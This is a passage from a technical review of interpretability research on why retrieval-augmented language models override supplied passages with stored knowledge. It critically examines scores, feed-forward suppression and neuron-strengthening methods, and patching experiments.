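GPT-4o then compared the responses with and without AARF and judged which were more truthful. The researchers report that AARF reduced hallucinations "to a certain extent" in all three Llama models. AARF is a more relevant test than tenfold amplification because it weakens the suspected blocks. However, it also strengthens the heads, so the comparison can't show whether weakening the blocks contributed anything.

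The judging was not blind. The published prompt labels the two responses "AARF answer" and "Baseline answer", in that order, and discourages the judge from declaring a tie. GPT-4o may have favoured the first response or the one not labelled "baseline". Neutral labels and a random order would have avoided both problems.

GPT-4o also judged only truthfulness. A response could improve because the model stopped giving a stored answer, or because stronger copying heads made it repeat more of the passage word for word. To tell whether AARF prevents overrides, researchers would need to know the model's answer without the passage and count how often that answer disappears.

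### Replacing the scores

Wang (2025), in *SEReDeEP*, kept the structure of ReDeEP but replaced both scores with ones based on semantic entropy. This quantity is high when a model, asked the same question repeatedly, gives answers with many different meanings. Wang trained linear probes to estimate it from a single hidden vector. The replacement for PKS is

|probe(x_mid) − probe(x_new)|

This score is less affected by differences in wording, but because it uses an absolute value, a block that makes the model more certain scores the same as one that makes it less certain by the same amount.

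Wang tested a Llama 3 model, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. On RAGTruth, the new detector had AUCs of 0.782, 0.703 and 0.784, compared with 0.783, 0.699 and 0.761 for ReDeEP. On HalluRAG, a set of questions and answers, it improved on ReDeEP by 0.001 to 0.025.

To check that the scores reflect the use of stored knowledge, Wang set the outputs of eight randomly chosen feed-forward blocks to zero, and the hallucination scores fell. But a block with zero output leaves x_new equal to x_mid, so it automatically contributes zero to the score, as it would to PKS. The scores were therefore likely to fall somewhat whether or not those blocks held any relevant knowledge.

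### Does PKS respond to stored knowledge?

In *LUMINA*, Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) point out that Sun and colleagues linked their scores to hallucination but did not check whether the scores measure the use of the passage or of stored knowledge. *LUMINA* proposes tests that a valid score should pass. For example, a score for stored knowledge should be higher when a model answers without a document than with one.

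Yeh and colleagues ran these tests on their own measure, which is higher when the logit lens prediction settles on the final word only in late layers. The measure passed in four models, including Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, but with more than 65,000 tokens, even small differences would be statistically significant. It is also computed from whole residual-stream vectors, so it doesn't separate feed-forward blocks from attention. The same tests could be run on PKS one block at a time.

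They also ran the original ReDeEP detector on the same models. On RAGTruth, its AUCs for the three Llama models were within 0.013 of the published token-level figures, and its AUC for Mistral-7B was 0.762. On HalluRAG, ReDeEP did worse than a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about its words, with AUCs of 0.677 versus 0.910 for Llama-2-7B and 0.787 versus 0.919 for Mistral-7B.

*Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) provides the best evidence that PKS responds to knowledge in the weights. The researchers added knowledge to a model's weights and compared its PKS with that of models given no added knowledge or given the retrieved text only in the prompt. Adding the knowledge to the weights raised PKS, even when both models had the text in the prompt.

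PKS would rise in this way if it measured stored knowledge, but also if the altered weights made the feed-forward blocks change the prediction more. Adding knowledge unrelated to the question would help distinguish these explanations. If PKS rose just as much, the increase would have little to do with recalling the relevant fact.

Researchers still use the score to measure stored knowledge. *Behavioral Probes for Information Flow in LLM Swarms* (2026) computes PKS in the last 10% of layers, which would be four blocks in a 32-layer model, and treats high values as a sign of memorised information. To justify this choice, it cites knowledge-editing research as evidence that facts lie mainly in later feed-forward layers. However, when Meng and colleagues traced and edited facts, their results pointed to the middle layers, at the subject's last token.

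### Qwen3 and a model that did not write the answer

In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis on Qwen3-0.6B, a small 28-layer model, with questions about companies' financial reports. They split 1,852 responses into 7,799 sentences and used an automatic detector and two language-model judges to label them.

Late-layer PKS was again higher in hallucinated responses, and ECS was higher in truthful ones. All the responses came from one kind of task, so the mix of tasks in RAGTruth can't explain these differences. However, the link between ECS and copying heads did not recur, so Tan and colleagues used all the heads in their detector instead of selecting copying heads.

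They then applied the detector to answers written by GPT-4.1 mini, still using scores from Qwen3-0.6B. It caught 94% of the hallucinated answers, and 63% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated. For Qwen3-0.6B's own answers, the figures were 90% and 64%.

This is convenient for detection, since the internal vectors of GPT-4.1 mini aren't public, but it makes the mechanism harder to infer. Scores from Qwen3-0.6B helped identify the errors, even though its feed-forward blocks could not have caused GPT-4.1 mini to fall back on stored knowledge.

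One possible reason is that an unsupported statement is hard for any model that reads the passage to predict, and late blocks change the prediction more when the next word is uncertain. If so, PKS would be higher for hallucinated text regardless of which model wrote it. A good test would be to compare hallucinated and truthful words to which the scoring model assigns equally low probability.

### Stronger feed-forward output in correct citations

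In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite pattern for citations. They gave Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B up to 15 documents and had the models write reports with source numbers after the claims. A citation counted as hallucinated if the cited document didn't support the claim. Llama-3.1-70B labelled the citations, and its judgements agreed fairly well with those of human assessors in a sample of 100.

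Dassen and colleagues replaced PKS with the length of the vector that a feed-forward block writes, partly because they consider the logit lens unreliable. In both models, the vectors written at the digit that names the source were significantly *longer* for correct citations than for hallucinated ones. They suggest that the blocks confirm the claim from stored knowledge, and conclude that strong feed-forward activity can help a model use its sources correctly.

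Vector length, like PKS, doesn't indicate a vector's direction or source, so the stronger output at correct digits doesn't establish that the blocks were recalling facts. A model can't determine from stored knowledge that a claim comes from source 1 and not source 2, because the numbering exists only in the prompt. The stronger output might come from processing the prompt's link between claim and source number, which would be a form of uptake. It might also reflect general confidence in the claim.

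The two findings don't necessarily contradict each other, because a digit in a citation is a different kind of token from the words of an answer, and the two scores measure different things. Dassen and colleagues tested a version of the original pair of scores, ECS and PKS, on the same citations. Depending on the classifier, the pair reached AUCs of 0.59 to 0.67 for the 3B model and 0.54 to 0.61 for the 8B model. Their own four scores reached 0.68 to 0.72 for the 3B model and 0.69 to 0.74 for the 8B model.

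One of the four is the cosine similarity between the output of attention and the output of the feed-forward block that follows it in the same layer. In the 3B model, the two outputs were more closely aligned for correct citations. In the 8B model, alignment was higher for correct citations with two classifiers but lower with the most accurate one. Dassen and colleagues infer that larger models use the two kinds of block in a more specialised way, but this conclusion is tentative because it rests on two models and 107 hallucinated citations from the larger one.

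## Weakening or strengthening feed-forward units

AARF both weakens feed-forward blocks and strengthens attention heads. In *ParamMute*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) switched off only feed-forward blocks and tested the model with and without further training. Other researchers have done nearly the opposite, strengthening a few feed-forward units that respond to the prompt. Both groups report that models then follow supplied facts more often.

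### Choosing the blocks to switch off

Huang and colleagues began with a pilot study of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer model. They asked it each question five times without a passage and kept the questions to which it gave the same answer at least three times. GPT-4o and GLM-4-plus then compared that answer with a passage containing the correct answer, and it counted as unfaithful if both judges found a conflict. The resulting benchmark, CoFaithfulQA, draws its questions from six existing datasets.

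For each answer and each layer, the researchers calculated

R = units with a positive coefficient / all units in the block

and averaged it over the answer's tokens. R was higher for unfaithful answers in layers 20 to 29. They ranked the layers by this difference and selected the top eight.

The model gave all of these answers before it received a passage. The pilot study therefore compares wrong recall with right recall, and the extra activity could reflect uncertainty about the answer instead of a tendency to override a passage. R also doesn't measure what the units output, and LLaMA 3's gated units can subtract their value vectors as well as add them.

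Huang and colleagues suppress a block by multiplying its coefficients by a number λ. In the main experiments λ is 0, so the eight blocks add nothing, while attention in the same layers still operates normally.

Lowering λ made the unfaithful answers less probable, and raising it to 1.25 made them more probable. The effect on faithful answers is less clear because the paper's appendix gives two conflicting descriptions of it. In one, suppression makes faithful answers more probable, and in the other it makes them slightly less probable. If both kinds of answer became less probable, the cause could be general damage to the model.

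### Suppression without training, and training without suppression

After switching off the blocks, Huang and colleagues trained a small set of added weights on about 32,600 questions with passages. The training minimises the average of two losses. Write a for the correct answer, q for the question and c for the passage:

loss 1 = −log P(a | q, c)

loss 2 = max(0, γ − log P(a | q, c) + log P(a | q))

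The first rewards correct answers when the passage is present. The second compares the answer's probability with and without the passage, using a margin γ that rises from 1 to 5 during training. At γ = 5, the penalty disappears only when the passage makes the answer at least e⁵, or about 148, times as probable. A model can reach that ratio by using the passage better or by losing its ability to answer without it.

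On CoFaithfulQA, the researchers tested only questions for which the passage was right and the stored answer wrong. These are the averages over the six datasets:

| Version of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | Gives the passage's answer (%) | Gives the stored answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 63.37 | 10.89 |
| Suppression only | 68.57 | 6.32 |
| Training only | 69.47 | 7.01 |
| Both | 69.54 | 6.18 |

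Suppression or training alone produces most of the improvement. Adding suppression to training hardly changes how often the model gives the passage's answer, and reduces how often it gives a stored answer by less than one percentage point. The method also improved eight other Llama and Qwen models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, but those comparisons combine suppression with training.

The suppression-only row is the best evidence in *ParamMute* that these blocks contribute to overrides. Suppressing them without any training reduced the rate of stored answers by over 40%, and the model gave the passage's answer more often.

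### Damage from suppression

Other measurements of the suppressed, untrained model are much less favourable. Huang and colleagues calculated the perplexity of the correct answer, which is one divided by the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. With the passage in the prompt, suppression raised perplexity from 7.35 to 46.89, so the geometric mean fell from about 14% to 2%. Without the passage, suppression raised perplexity from 28.44 to 261.89.

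Loss of recall would explain the increase without the passage but not the increase with it, since the passage contains the answer. On a logarithmic scale, the increase with the passage is 83% as large as the one without it, so most of the damage is not specific to recall.

The suppressed model's responses also became less similar to the stored answer (from 0.63 to 0.49), as intended, but they became less similar to the passage's answer too (from 0.81 to 0.63). The second drop is hard to reconcile with the higher score in the table. Perhaps the model more often mentioned the right answer somewhere in a response that was otherwise worse.

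Training repaired the damage when a passage was present, lowering perplexity to 1.62 and raising similarity to the passage's answer to 0.91. Without a passage, Huang and colleagues report infinite perplexity for the trained model. The second loss encourages this, so suppression is not the only cause of the lost recall. They did not test reasoning or other general abilities.

### Other layers and attention blocks

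To check their choice of blocks, the researchers repeated the procedure, including the training, with other parts of the model switched off.

| Switched off before training | Gives the passage's answer (%) | Gives the stored answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.47 | 7.01 |
| Selected feed-forward blocks | 69.54 | 6.18 |
| Random feed-forward blocks | 67.65 | 7.20 |
| Middle feed-forward blocks | 67.11 | 6.85 |
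| Bottom feed-forward blocks | 62.29 | 7.15 |
| Attention in the selected layers | 68.35 | 6.81 |
| Selected layers entirely | 62.52 | 6.03 |

Removing random, middle or bottom blocks did not clearly reduce stored answers compared with training alone, so the choice of layers seems to matter. But the advantage over random blocks is only about one answer in a hundred, and another training run could change a gap that small. The same controls without training would be more informative, because training can compensate for much of what a missing block did.

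The number of blocks switched off also matters. When Huang and colleagues switched off ten or more, the model gave the passage's answer much less often. They infer that some of these blocks do more than store knowledge.

### IRCAN and context-aware neurons

Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *IRCAN*, searched for individual units that help a model use its prompt. They first record a unit's coefficient when the model receives only the question, v_q, and then its coefficient when the prompt also contains the supplied information, v_c. Keeping that information in the prompt, they then apply almost the same formula that Dai and colleagues used for knowledge neurons, but start from v_q instead of zero. With P as the probability of the supplied answer,

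score = ∫ P′(v) dv from v_q to v_c = P(v_c) − P(v_q)

A unit's score is how much the answer's probability would fall if that unit alone behaved as though the supplied information were missing. Shi and colleagues select up to 16 units that score highly across many examples and multiply their weights by a number between 2 and 20, tuned on separate data.

A high score doesn't mean that a unit carries the supplied fact. In the earlier block with two units, the sentence about Rome raises the Rome unit's coefficient from 0 to 3 and leaves the Paris unit's at 2. If Rome and Paris are the only possible answers, the Rome unit scores 0.73 − 0.12 = 0.61 and the Paris unit scores zero.

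If the Paris unit instead has the key (1, −1), the sentence about Rome turns it off. "Rome" then has a probability of 0.95, which falls to 0.73 when the unit's coefficient is restored to 2, so the unit scores 0.22. The method could then select the unit as context-aware and strengthen it, which would favour "Paris" in any prompt that left the unit partly on.

In the main test, MemoTrap, models must complete familiar sayings with unfamiliar endings. For example, a model must end a quote beginning "Long absent, soon" with "returned" instead of the usual "forgotten". Strengthening the selected units raised LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy from 24.52% to 56.08% and cut its rate of familiar endings from 50.96% to 18.55%. LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy rose from 20.26% to 47.76%, but Gemma-2B's rose only from 23.24% to 24.73%.

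Strengthening or zeroing the same number of random units left accuracy close to the original model's, on average over ten draws. Strengthening the selected units therefore has a large and specific effect, but their effect at normal strength may be much smaller, as with the reversed attention head in Pythia. Accuracy was far lower when the selected units were zeroed than when they were strengthened, but zeroing them would show that the model needs them only if accuracy fell below the unmodified model's.

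MemoTrap prompts also name the exact word to produce. A unit could help by favouring any word from the prompt, without binding anything.

The gains were smaller on multiple-choice questions that came with an explanation supporting a wrong option, where choosing that option counted as correct. LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct's score rose from 39.93% to 42.72% on one dataset and from 57.40% to 57.87% on another. Rewording the prompt to ask for someone's opinion raised the same model's scores to 60.23% and 73.80%.

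Shi and colleagues' method changed the average over six benchmarks by less than 0.6 points for six of the nine models, and they conclude that it rarely affects general abilities. But LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 50.72% to 36.92%, and LLaMA-2-13B's fell from 23.12% to 12.36%. LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct lost eight points on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge.

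### Five units in Llama 3

IRCAN has had mixed results with retrieved passages. In *SPARK*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied it to Qwen3-1.7B, and the model's average word-overlap score on six datasets fell from 56.02 to 45.09. Qwen3-8B's score fell by about one point.

Kim and Park (2026), in *SCoNE*, adapted the method to prompts that mix useful and irrelevant documents. They chose units whose scores were high and varied from question to question. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they strengthened just five of the 458,752 units sevenfold, and average accuracy over seven datasets rose from 55.14% to 58.89%, compared with 57.00% for IRCAN. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the gain was about one percentage point.

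The control with random units is convincing evidence that the choice of units matters. On three of the datasets, Llama averaged 54.49% unmodified, between 54.35% and 54.50% with five random units strengthened, and 58.60% with the selected units strengthened.

It is less clear whether the selected units help the model use supplied facts. Kim and Park counted a response as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it. When GPT-5-mini judged the responses instead, the gains on the three datasets shrank from 3.0–5.7 points to 0.9–2.3 points. Accuracy also rose from 15.16% to 19.59% on HotpotQA questions for which no retrieved document contained the answer. The units may simply make the model more likely to attempt an answer.

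The activations fit this more general role. The most active unit, in layer 30, had an average coefficient of 6.85 when the prompt contained two useful documents and 5.89 when it contained two irrelevant ones. The unit responds to useful evidence, but most of its activity doesn't depend on whether the documents are useful.

### Is a whole block too coarse?

If some units in a block promote "Rome" and others "Paris", switching off the block removes both contributions. In the two-unit example, switching off the block lowers "Rome" by one point relative to "Paris" when attention delivers the supplied fact strongly, but raises it by one point when attention delivers the fact weakly. The same intervention can therefore prevent an override in one prompt and cause one in another.

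Two of Kim and Park's five units are in layers 21 and 27 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, within the range where Huang and colleagues found excess activity in the same model. This suggests that one block can contain some units worth strengthening and others worth weakening. However, Kim and Park strengthened all five units together, so these two may have contributed little. The increase in perplexity when the passage was present is better evidence that switching off the blocks removes something the model needs to use supplied facts.

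*CoRect* takes a narrower approach and changes one direction in a block's output. Let u be the output and w the unembedding vector of the word that the context supports, here "Rome". If u·w is negative, the block is lowering the score of "Rome", and the method adds

−α (u·w / ‖w‖²) w

With α = 1, this cancels the block's direct effect on "Rome" and leaves everything at right angles to w unchanged. With α above 1, the block promotes "Rome" instead, so a better answer would no longer show that the block's suppression caused the error. When Li, Huang and colleagues ran the method on their six datasets, the average score rose from 56.02 to 60.84 in Qwen3-1.7B but fell from 75.08 to 61.01 in Qwen3-8B.

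*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) used a gentler intervention on a group of "entropy neurons", which mainly affect how spread out a model's predicted probabilities are. It replaced each neuron's activation with its average value and counted how often the model switched between the answer in the prompt and the one from stored knowledge. This significantly changed which source the models used. Units can therefore influence the choice without storing or carrying either answer, perhaps by changing the model's confidence.

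*SPARK*, which shares several researchers with *ParamMute*, keeps the whole block as its unit but lets the strength vary from token to token. It multiplies the output of the block in layer l by

g = 2 × sigmoid(w_l·h + b_l)

where h is the vector entering the block, and w_l and b_l are learned. The gate g can range from 0 to 2 and starts at 1. The researchers trained only the gates, rewarding correct answers in the required format.

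Averaged over three datasets, Qwen3-1.7B scored 59.94 unmodified, 69.11 with token-dependent gates, and 60.16 with a fixed gate on each block, trained in the same way. The corresponding scores for Qwen3-8B were 78.31, 79.21 and 78.34. Almost all of the improvement came from letting the gate's strength depend on the token, so a block may be a workable unit to weaken or strengthen if its strength can change with the input.

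However, part of the smaller model's gain had little to do with supplied facts. Training the gates with a reward for format alone raised its score to 65.20, which accounted for more than half of the improvement.

### Following false passages

A model that copies every passage would do very well on CoFaithfulQA, because the passages in that test are always right. Huang and colleagues also used ConFiQA, whose passages are deliberately false, and counted following them as success. The full method raised LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct's success rate on ConFiQA from 22.52% to 69.83%, though the paper's main results imply a lower starting point of about 15%. This is the largest gain in *ParamMute*, and it means the model followed false passages much more often. A user asking what a document states may want this, but it is a risk when a search system retrieves a page with an error.

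This increase is possible without suppression. Ordinary training on questions with passages reached about 67%. On the simplest part of ConFiQA, attributing the passage to a speaker named Bob and asking for Bob's opinion raised the rate from 26.24% to 66.22% without changing the model. Unmodified models may also follow false passages much more often than ConFiQA suggests. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites 2024 work by Xie and colleagues in which models followed fluent false passages 96% of the time.

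*SPARK* trained its gates on conflicts where only the passage was right and on conflicts where only the stored answer was right. The gates improved Qwen3-8B's use of stored knowledge but not its use of supplied facts. Averaged over six datasets, its score rose from 40.5 to 52.0 when only the stored answer was right and stayed at 66.1 when only the passage was right.

Many of the "wrong" passages in this test were merely irrelevant. For a question about the footballer Joe Ford, the model received a passage about Peter Ford, so answering from stored knowledge didn't override anything the passage stated. On ConFiQA, where the passages do contradict stored knowledge, the gates made Qwen3-8B follow false passages slightly more often on simple questions (28.6% instead of 27.2%) and clearly more often on questions with several steps (30.3% instead of 21.3%). The gates reduced general knowledge only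 slightly, with MMLU scores falling by 0.1 points for Qwen3-8B and 1.2 for Qwen3-1.7B.

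## Whether weak grounding comes before the override

Switching off feed-forward blocks or strengthening single units can change which answer a model gives, but that doesn't show what went wrong first in the unmodified model. The model may have given the stored answer, "Paris", because it represented the supplied answer, "Rome", weakly, or the stored answer may have overridden a good representation of "Rome".

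### Three accounts of an override

The supplied fact can fail at three points on its way to the answer:

- **Encoding failure:** the vectors at the fact's own tokens never came to represent clearly that Rome is where the tower is.
- **Reading failure:** those vectors represented the fact well, but attention didn't bring it to the answer position.
- **Overwriting:** "Rome" reached the answer position, and later blocks then put "Paris" ahead.

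Three methods give different results depending on which account is correct. A probe is a small classifier trained to extract a piece of information from a vector. The patches come from a run in which the model answered "Rome".

| Account | Logit lens at the answer position | Probe for the supplied answer | Patch from a successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | "Rome" never leads | Weak at the fact's tokens and at the answer position | Copying the vectors at the fact's tokens restores "Rome" |
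| Reading failure | "Rome" never leads | Strong at the fact's tokens, weak at the answer position | Copying the fact's tokens has little effect, but copying attention outputs at the answer position restores "Rome" |
| Overwriting | "Rome" leads in the middle layers, then loses | Strong at both | Only copying late outputs at the answer position restores "Rome" |

The lens can't distinguish an encoding failure from a reading failure, because "Rome" is missing from the answer position in both. The probe can, but only if it tests for the pairing of the city with its landmark, since a probe at the token "Rome" will always detect the word itself. Under overwriting, the probe may still detect "Rome" after the lens no longer does, because a block can add "Paris" without removing "Rome".

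A probe can also predict overrides without showing how they happen. *MemoReason* (2026) cites 2024 work by Tighidet and colleagues in which a model's activations predicted whether it would use the prompt or its stored knowledge. Such a probe might detect only how familiar the subject is, which would be enough to predict overrides.

Patches are more informative, but a patch can repair the answer by acting either at the failed step or after it. Copying the whole vector at the answer position from a late layer therefore works under all three accounts. A patch that does not repair the answer is more useful, because it suggests that the copied part was already correct.

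The accounts can also be partly true together, because an override depends on how strongly the model recalls one answer relative to how strongly the supplied fact supports another. Suppose that in a failed run the supplied fact adds 2 points to "Rome" and recall adds 3 to "Paris". If the supplied fact adds 4 points in successful runs and recall still adds 3, the failure comes from weak encoding or reading of the supplied fact. If the supplied fact still adds 2 in successful runs but recall adds only 1, the failure comes from unusually strong recall.

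### Why a late score can't choose between them

The Semantic Alignment Score (SAS), which was lower for hallucinated answers, comes from the second-to-last layer. By that layer, nearly every block that could overwrite the supplied fact has written its output.

Suppose the first entry of a vector measures agreement with the fact about Rome and the second measures agreement with "Paris". In overwriting, the stream in the middle layers might be (4, 1), whose cosine similarity with the Rome fact is 0.97. Late blocks then add (−3, 2), which gives (1, 3) and a similarity of 0.32. In a reading failure, the stream in the middle layers might be (1, 1), with a similarity of 0.71. Late blocks then add (0, 2), which again gives (1, 3). The two failures have the same SAS, although the model had represented the supplied fact very well in the overwriting case.

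Averaging over answer tokens adds a similar problem. Once the model produces a wrong token, every later token depends on it, so low scores on the later tokens may result from that error.

Attention measurements also don't establish whether weak grounding comes before the override. Sun and colleagues found that the model attended to relevant text in 77.5% of the cases where it hallucinated. This is some evidence against a reading failure, but an attention head can attend to a span without carrying its content to the answer.

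### Answers that lead and then lose

The lens results in *CoRect* match what overwriting predicts. In 282 of the 500 wrong answers, the correct word ranked first at some layer, and in 128 of those it stayed first until the last layer. In one of the paper's examples, the passage says Britain's right-to-buy scheme started in 1980, but the model answers 1979. In the other 218 wrong answers, the correct word never ranked first, as encoding and reading failures would predict, though the lens may also have missed it.

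*CoRect* attributes the overwriting to certain deep feed-forward blocks, but its counts come from the residual stream and so don't identify the responsible block.

The paper's correction method acts on feed-forward outputs. On NQ-Swap, a set of questions whose passages contradict what models have learned, it raised LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy from 60.67% to 79.32%. But context-aware decoding reached 80.10% without changing the internal layers, by comparing the model's final word scores with and without the passage. An improvement of this size therefore doesn't show that the correction acted where the error began.

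### Distributional Semantics Tracing

Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, try to find the layer at which an error becomes fixed. Their method combines causal tracing, patching and a search for the input tokens that trigger the error. From these it builds a network of concepts for each layer, with a strength for each link. They call a path through the network contextual if it supports the right reading of the prompt, and associative if it follows a misleading association. Their score is

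DSS = total strength of correct contextual paths / total strength of all active paths

In one example from Qwen 3, the context pointed to a river, but an association with money led to the wrong answer. Tracking the score through the layers gives three points:

- The onset is where the score begins to fall and a competing association appears. In the example, "money" began to compete with "river" at layer 15.
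- The inversion is where the wrong path becomes stronger than the right one. With one path of each kind, the score falls below one half here.
- The commitment layer is where the score has collapsed and the wrong path has stopped changing much. In the example, this had happened by layer 28.

A lead for "river" that slowly disappears looks like overwriting. But the definitions assume that the correct path starts ahead and then declines, so they are less suited to an error in which the model never registered the context. The prompt also tests the meaning of an ambiguous word, not a supplied fact that contradicts a stored one.

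Bhatia and colleagues call the commitment layer a point of no return. The curve alone can't establish this, because a score that has levelled off might still recover if something changed. A direct test would take the ambiguous word's representation from a run where the model interprets the word correctly and patch it in at successive layers. If they are right, the patch should stop helping at about the commitment layer.

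Across prompts, the average score correlated with the hallucination rate at −0.863. This is much stronger than any correlation reported for SAS, but the score for a whole prompt comes from the network at the final layer. A low score could therefore be the error itself, just before it is output. Calculating the score also requires knowing which path is correct.

The researchers are more cautious in the paper's limitations section than in its abstract. They acknowledge that they haven't causally isolated the two kinds of path, and they don't claim that associative activity occurs only in feed-forward blocks. They base the link between those blocks and misleading associations on earlier research on key-value memories.

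### Facts that arrive too late

In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) used interventions to test whether weak grounding comes before the override. In some prompts, they told the model to forget what it knew about geography because Egypt's capital had just been renamed from Cairo to Beirut. They then asked, as separate yes-or-no questions, whether the capital was named Beirut and whether it was named Cairo. Adding unrelated sentences around the announcement made Gemma-2-9B much less accurate.

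Their explanation is a race between two processes. In one, the vector at "Egypt" is updated with the new information about Beirut. In the other, the tokens of the question take in information from "Egypt". If they do so before the vector is updated, they get the old version, and any later improvement at "Egypt" doesn't help. This is a mixture of encoding and reading failure, since the model does encode the fact, but too late for the answer position to use.

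Several results fit this explanation. Attention to the subject peaked in the middle layers, and the lens began to separate right from wrong answers at around layer 20, about halfway up. Blocking attention to the announcement lowered accuracy, and blocking attention to the unrelated sentences raised it, but only in the first half of the layers.

The patches provide the best evidence. Lepori and colleagues took the vector at the subject from a prompt without the unrelated sentences and copied it into the same layer of a prompt that included them. Accuracy rose, as expected if the model had encoded the fact poorly. They also used backpatching, which copies the subject's vector from a later layer into an earlier layer of the same run. This raised accuracy too, so a better version of the vector had existed in the failed run but had formed too late.

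A backpatched vector passes through some layers twice, and the extra processing might explain the gain. To rule this out, the researchers held the vector fixed in all the layers between the source and target layers, and the gain was similar.

They counted a question pair as correct if any of the layers they tried worked, which favours patching. But random noise, with 20 attempts at each layer, helped only slightly. The patches replaced whole residual-stream vectors, so they don't show whether attention or feed-forward blocks caused the delay.

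### Recall that begins before the conflict registers

Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, separated the two kinds of block using models that accept both images and text. Each prompt contained a false statement in text, such as one placing the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo, followed by a question that either named the subject or showed a picture of it. They kept only cases in which the model could recognise the subject and answer correctly without the false statement.

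Models gave the stored answer more often for pictures than for names, though not in every case. When asked for a building's country, Gemma-3-12B gave the stored answer for 2% of named buildings and 83% of pictured ones. When asked for an artwork's artist, Ministral-3-8B gave it for 26% of named artworks and 75% of pictured ones. Gemma-3-27B had no such gap for either question.

To find out why, the researchers blocked attention from the subject's tokens in the question to the false statement, in every layer up to a chosen one. With named subjects, this shifted the models strongly towards the stored answer. Restoring the feed-forward outputs at the subject's tokens to their values from the normal run, while keeping the attention blocked, removed most of the shift.

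They conclude that early attention to the supplied statement normally suppresses feed-forward recall at the subject. The model takes more layers to identify a pictured subject, and by then the feed-forward blocks have recalled the stored answer. Blocking attention had only a small effect on pictured subjects, as we'd expect if the statement was suppressing little recall.

The restored feed-forward outputs could also have worked by carrying "Tokyo" themselves. The researchers measured

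M = log P(stored answer) − log P(supplied answer)

and M falls whether the outputs contain less "Paris" or more "Tokyo". Another experiment favours suppression. Removing five consecutive feed-forward blocks at the subject's tokens moved the models away from the stored answer for pictures but had much less effect for names. If those blocks had been carrying a good deal of "Tokyo" for named subjects, removing them should have brought "Paris" back.

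Backpatching supports the timing explanation. When the researchers copied the vectors for the picture from the second half of the layers into the first layer, the rate of stored answers fell, eventually to near the rate for named subjects. Putting the same picture in the false statement and the question also lowered the rate, but a different picture of the same subject lowered it less. Asking the models to reason step by step left a gap of 16 to 31 percentage points between pictures and names.

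In these experiments, the model first fails to connect the subject with the supplied statement, and then recalls the stored fact that overrides it. This agrees with part of the account by Li and colleagues, in which weak grounding leads the model back to stored knowledge. But the mechanism is different. Early attention from the subject to the statement is missing, and the feed-forward blocks then recall the stored fact as they would if the statement weren't in the prompt.

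It also puts the decisive recall much earlier than *ReDeEP* and *CoRect* do, at the subject's tokens instead of in late blocks at the answer position. Both could occur in one model, because a stored answer recalled early might become the most likely output only in the last layers. However, the comparison between pictures and names may not explain failures in text alone, where the model usually recognises the subject quickly.

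### Early and late failures of recall

Models also fail to recall facts when the prompt supplies none, and those errors have more than one source too. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J complete about 80,000 sentences. For each wrong answer, they applied the lens to the feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token and recorded the correct word's best rank across the layers.

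If the word never reached the top 1% of the vocabulary, they called the error an enrichment failure, because the early and middle feed-forward blocks hadn't retrieved enough about the subject. If it did, they called the error an extraction failure, because the information was there but later attention heads hadn't picked it out. The word reached the top 1% for nearly all correct answers.

| Model | Correct answers (%) | Enrichment failures (% of errors) | Extraction failures (% of errors) |
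|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 49.7 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 24.8 | 30.2 | 69.8 |
| GPT-J | 26.6 | 67.3 | 32.7 |

Enrichment failures tended to involve little-known subjects and odd answers. For example, one model completed a prompt about when the band Mountain City Four formed with "in December". In extraction failures, the subject was often more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one.

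The 1% cut-off is loose. For Llama 2 it includes the top 320 words, and a country could rank that high for almost any subject related to places. In some of the extraction failures, the model may therefore have retrieved very little about the particular subject.

A patching experiment provides separate evidence. The researchers looked for noise on the subject that made the model favour the correct answer, then restored single activations from the original run, in which the model had answered wrongly. The clearest effects came from lower feed-forward blocks in enrichment failures and from upper attention blocks in extraction failures. The sizes of these effects are harder to interpret because the paper describes comparing the patched run with the noisy run, but its formula uses the original run instead.

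Only part of this applies to overrides. Yu, Cao and colleagues state that they study answers that contradict the world, not answers that contradict a supplied text. In an override, the model has recalled a stored answer, but a model that fails to retrieve "Paris" at "Tower" has no stored answer to use in place of the supplied one. Enrichment failure should therefore make overrides *less* common.

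Extraction failure is closer to a reading failure, since several candidates are available and attention delivers the wrong one. The mix of early and late failures in simple recall also varies so much between models that a single account of overrides may not fit them all.

### When an edited fact gives way to the old one

A fact written into feed-forward weights makes a useful contrast with a supplied one, because there is no doubt that a feed-forward block outputs it. Let m be the list of coefficients in a block and W the matrix that holds its value vectors, so that the block writes Wm. ROME, the editing method of Meng and colleagues, finds an output v* that makes the model answer "Rome". It then changes W so that the coefficients at "Tower", written m*, produce that output. *CoRect* derives the change in an appendix:

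ΔW = (v* − Wm*) (C⁻¹m*)ᵀ / (m*ᵀC⁻¹m*)

C is the average of mmᵀ over ordinary text, and including it limits the effect on other facts. Multiplying ΔW by m* gives v* − Wm*, which is exactly the difference needed. Because ΔW has rank one, for any other coefficients m the edit adds that same vector multiplied by

s = (m*ᵀC⁻¹m) / (m*ᵀC⁻¹m*)

For m* itself, s is 1. If earlier text changes the coefficients at "Tower" so that s falls to 0.4, the block adds only 40% of the intended push towards "Rome".

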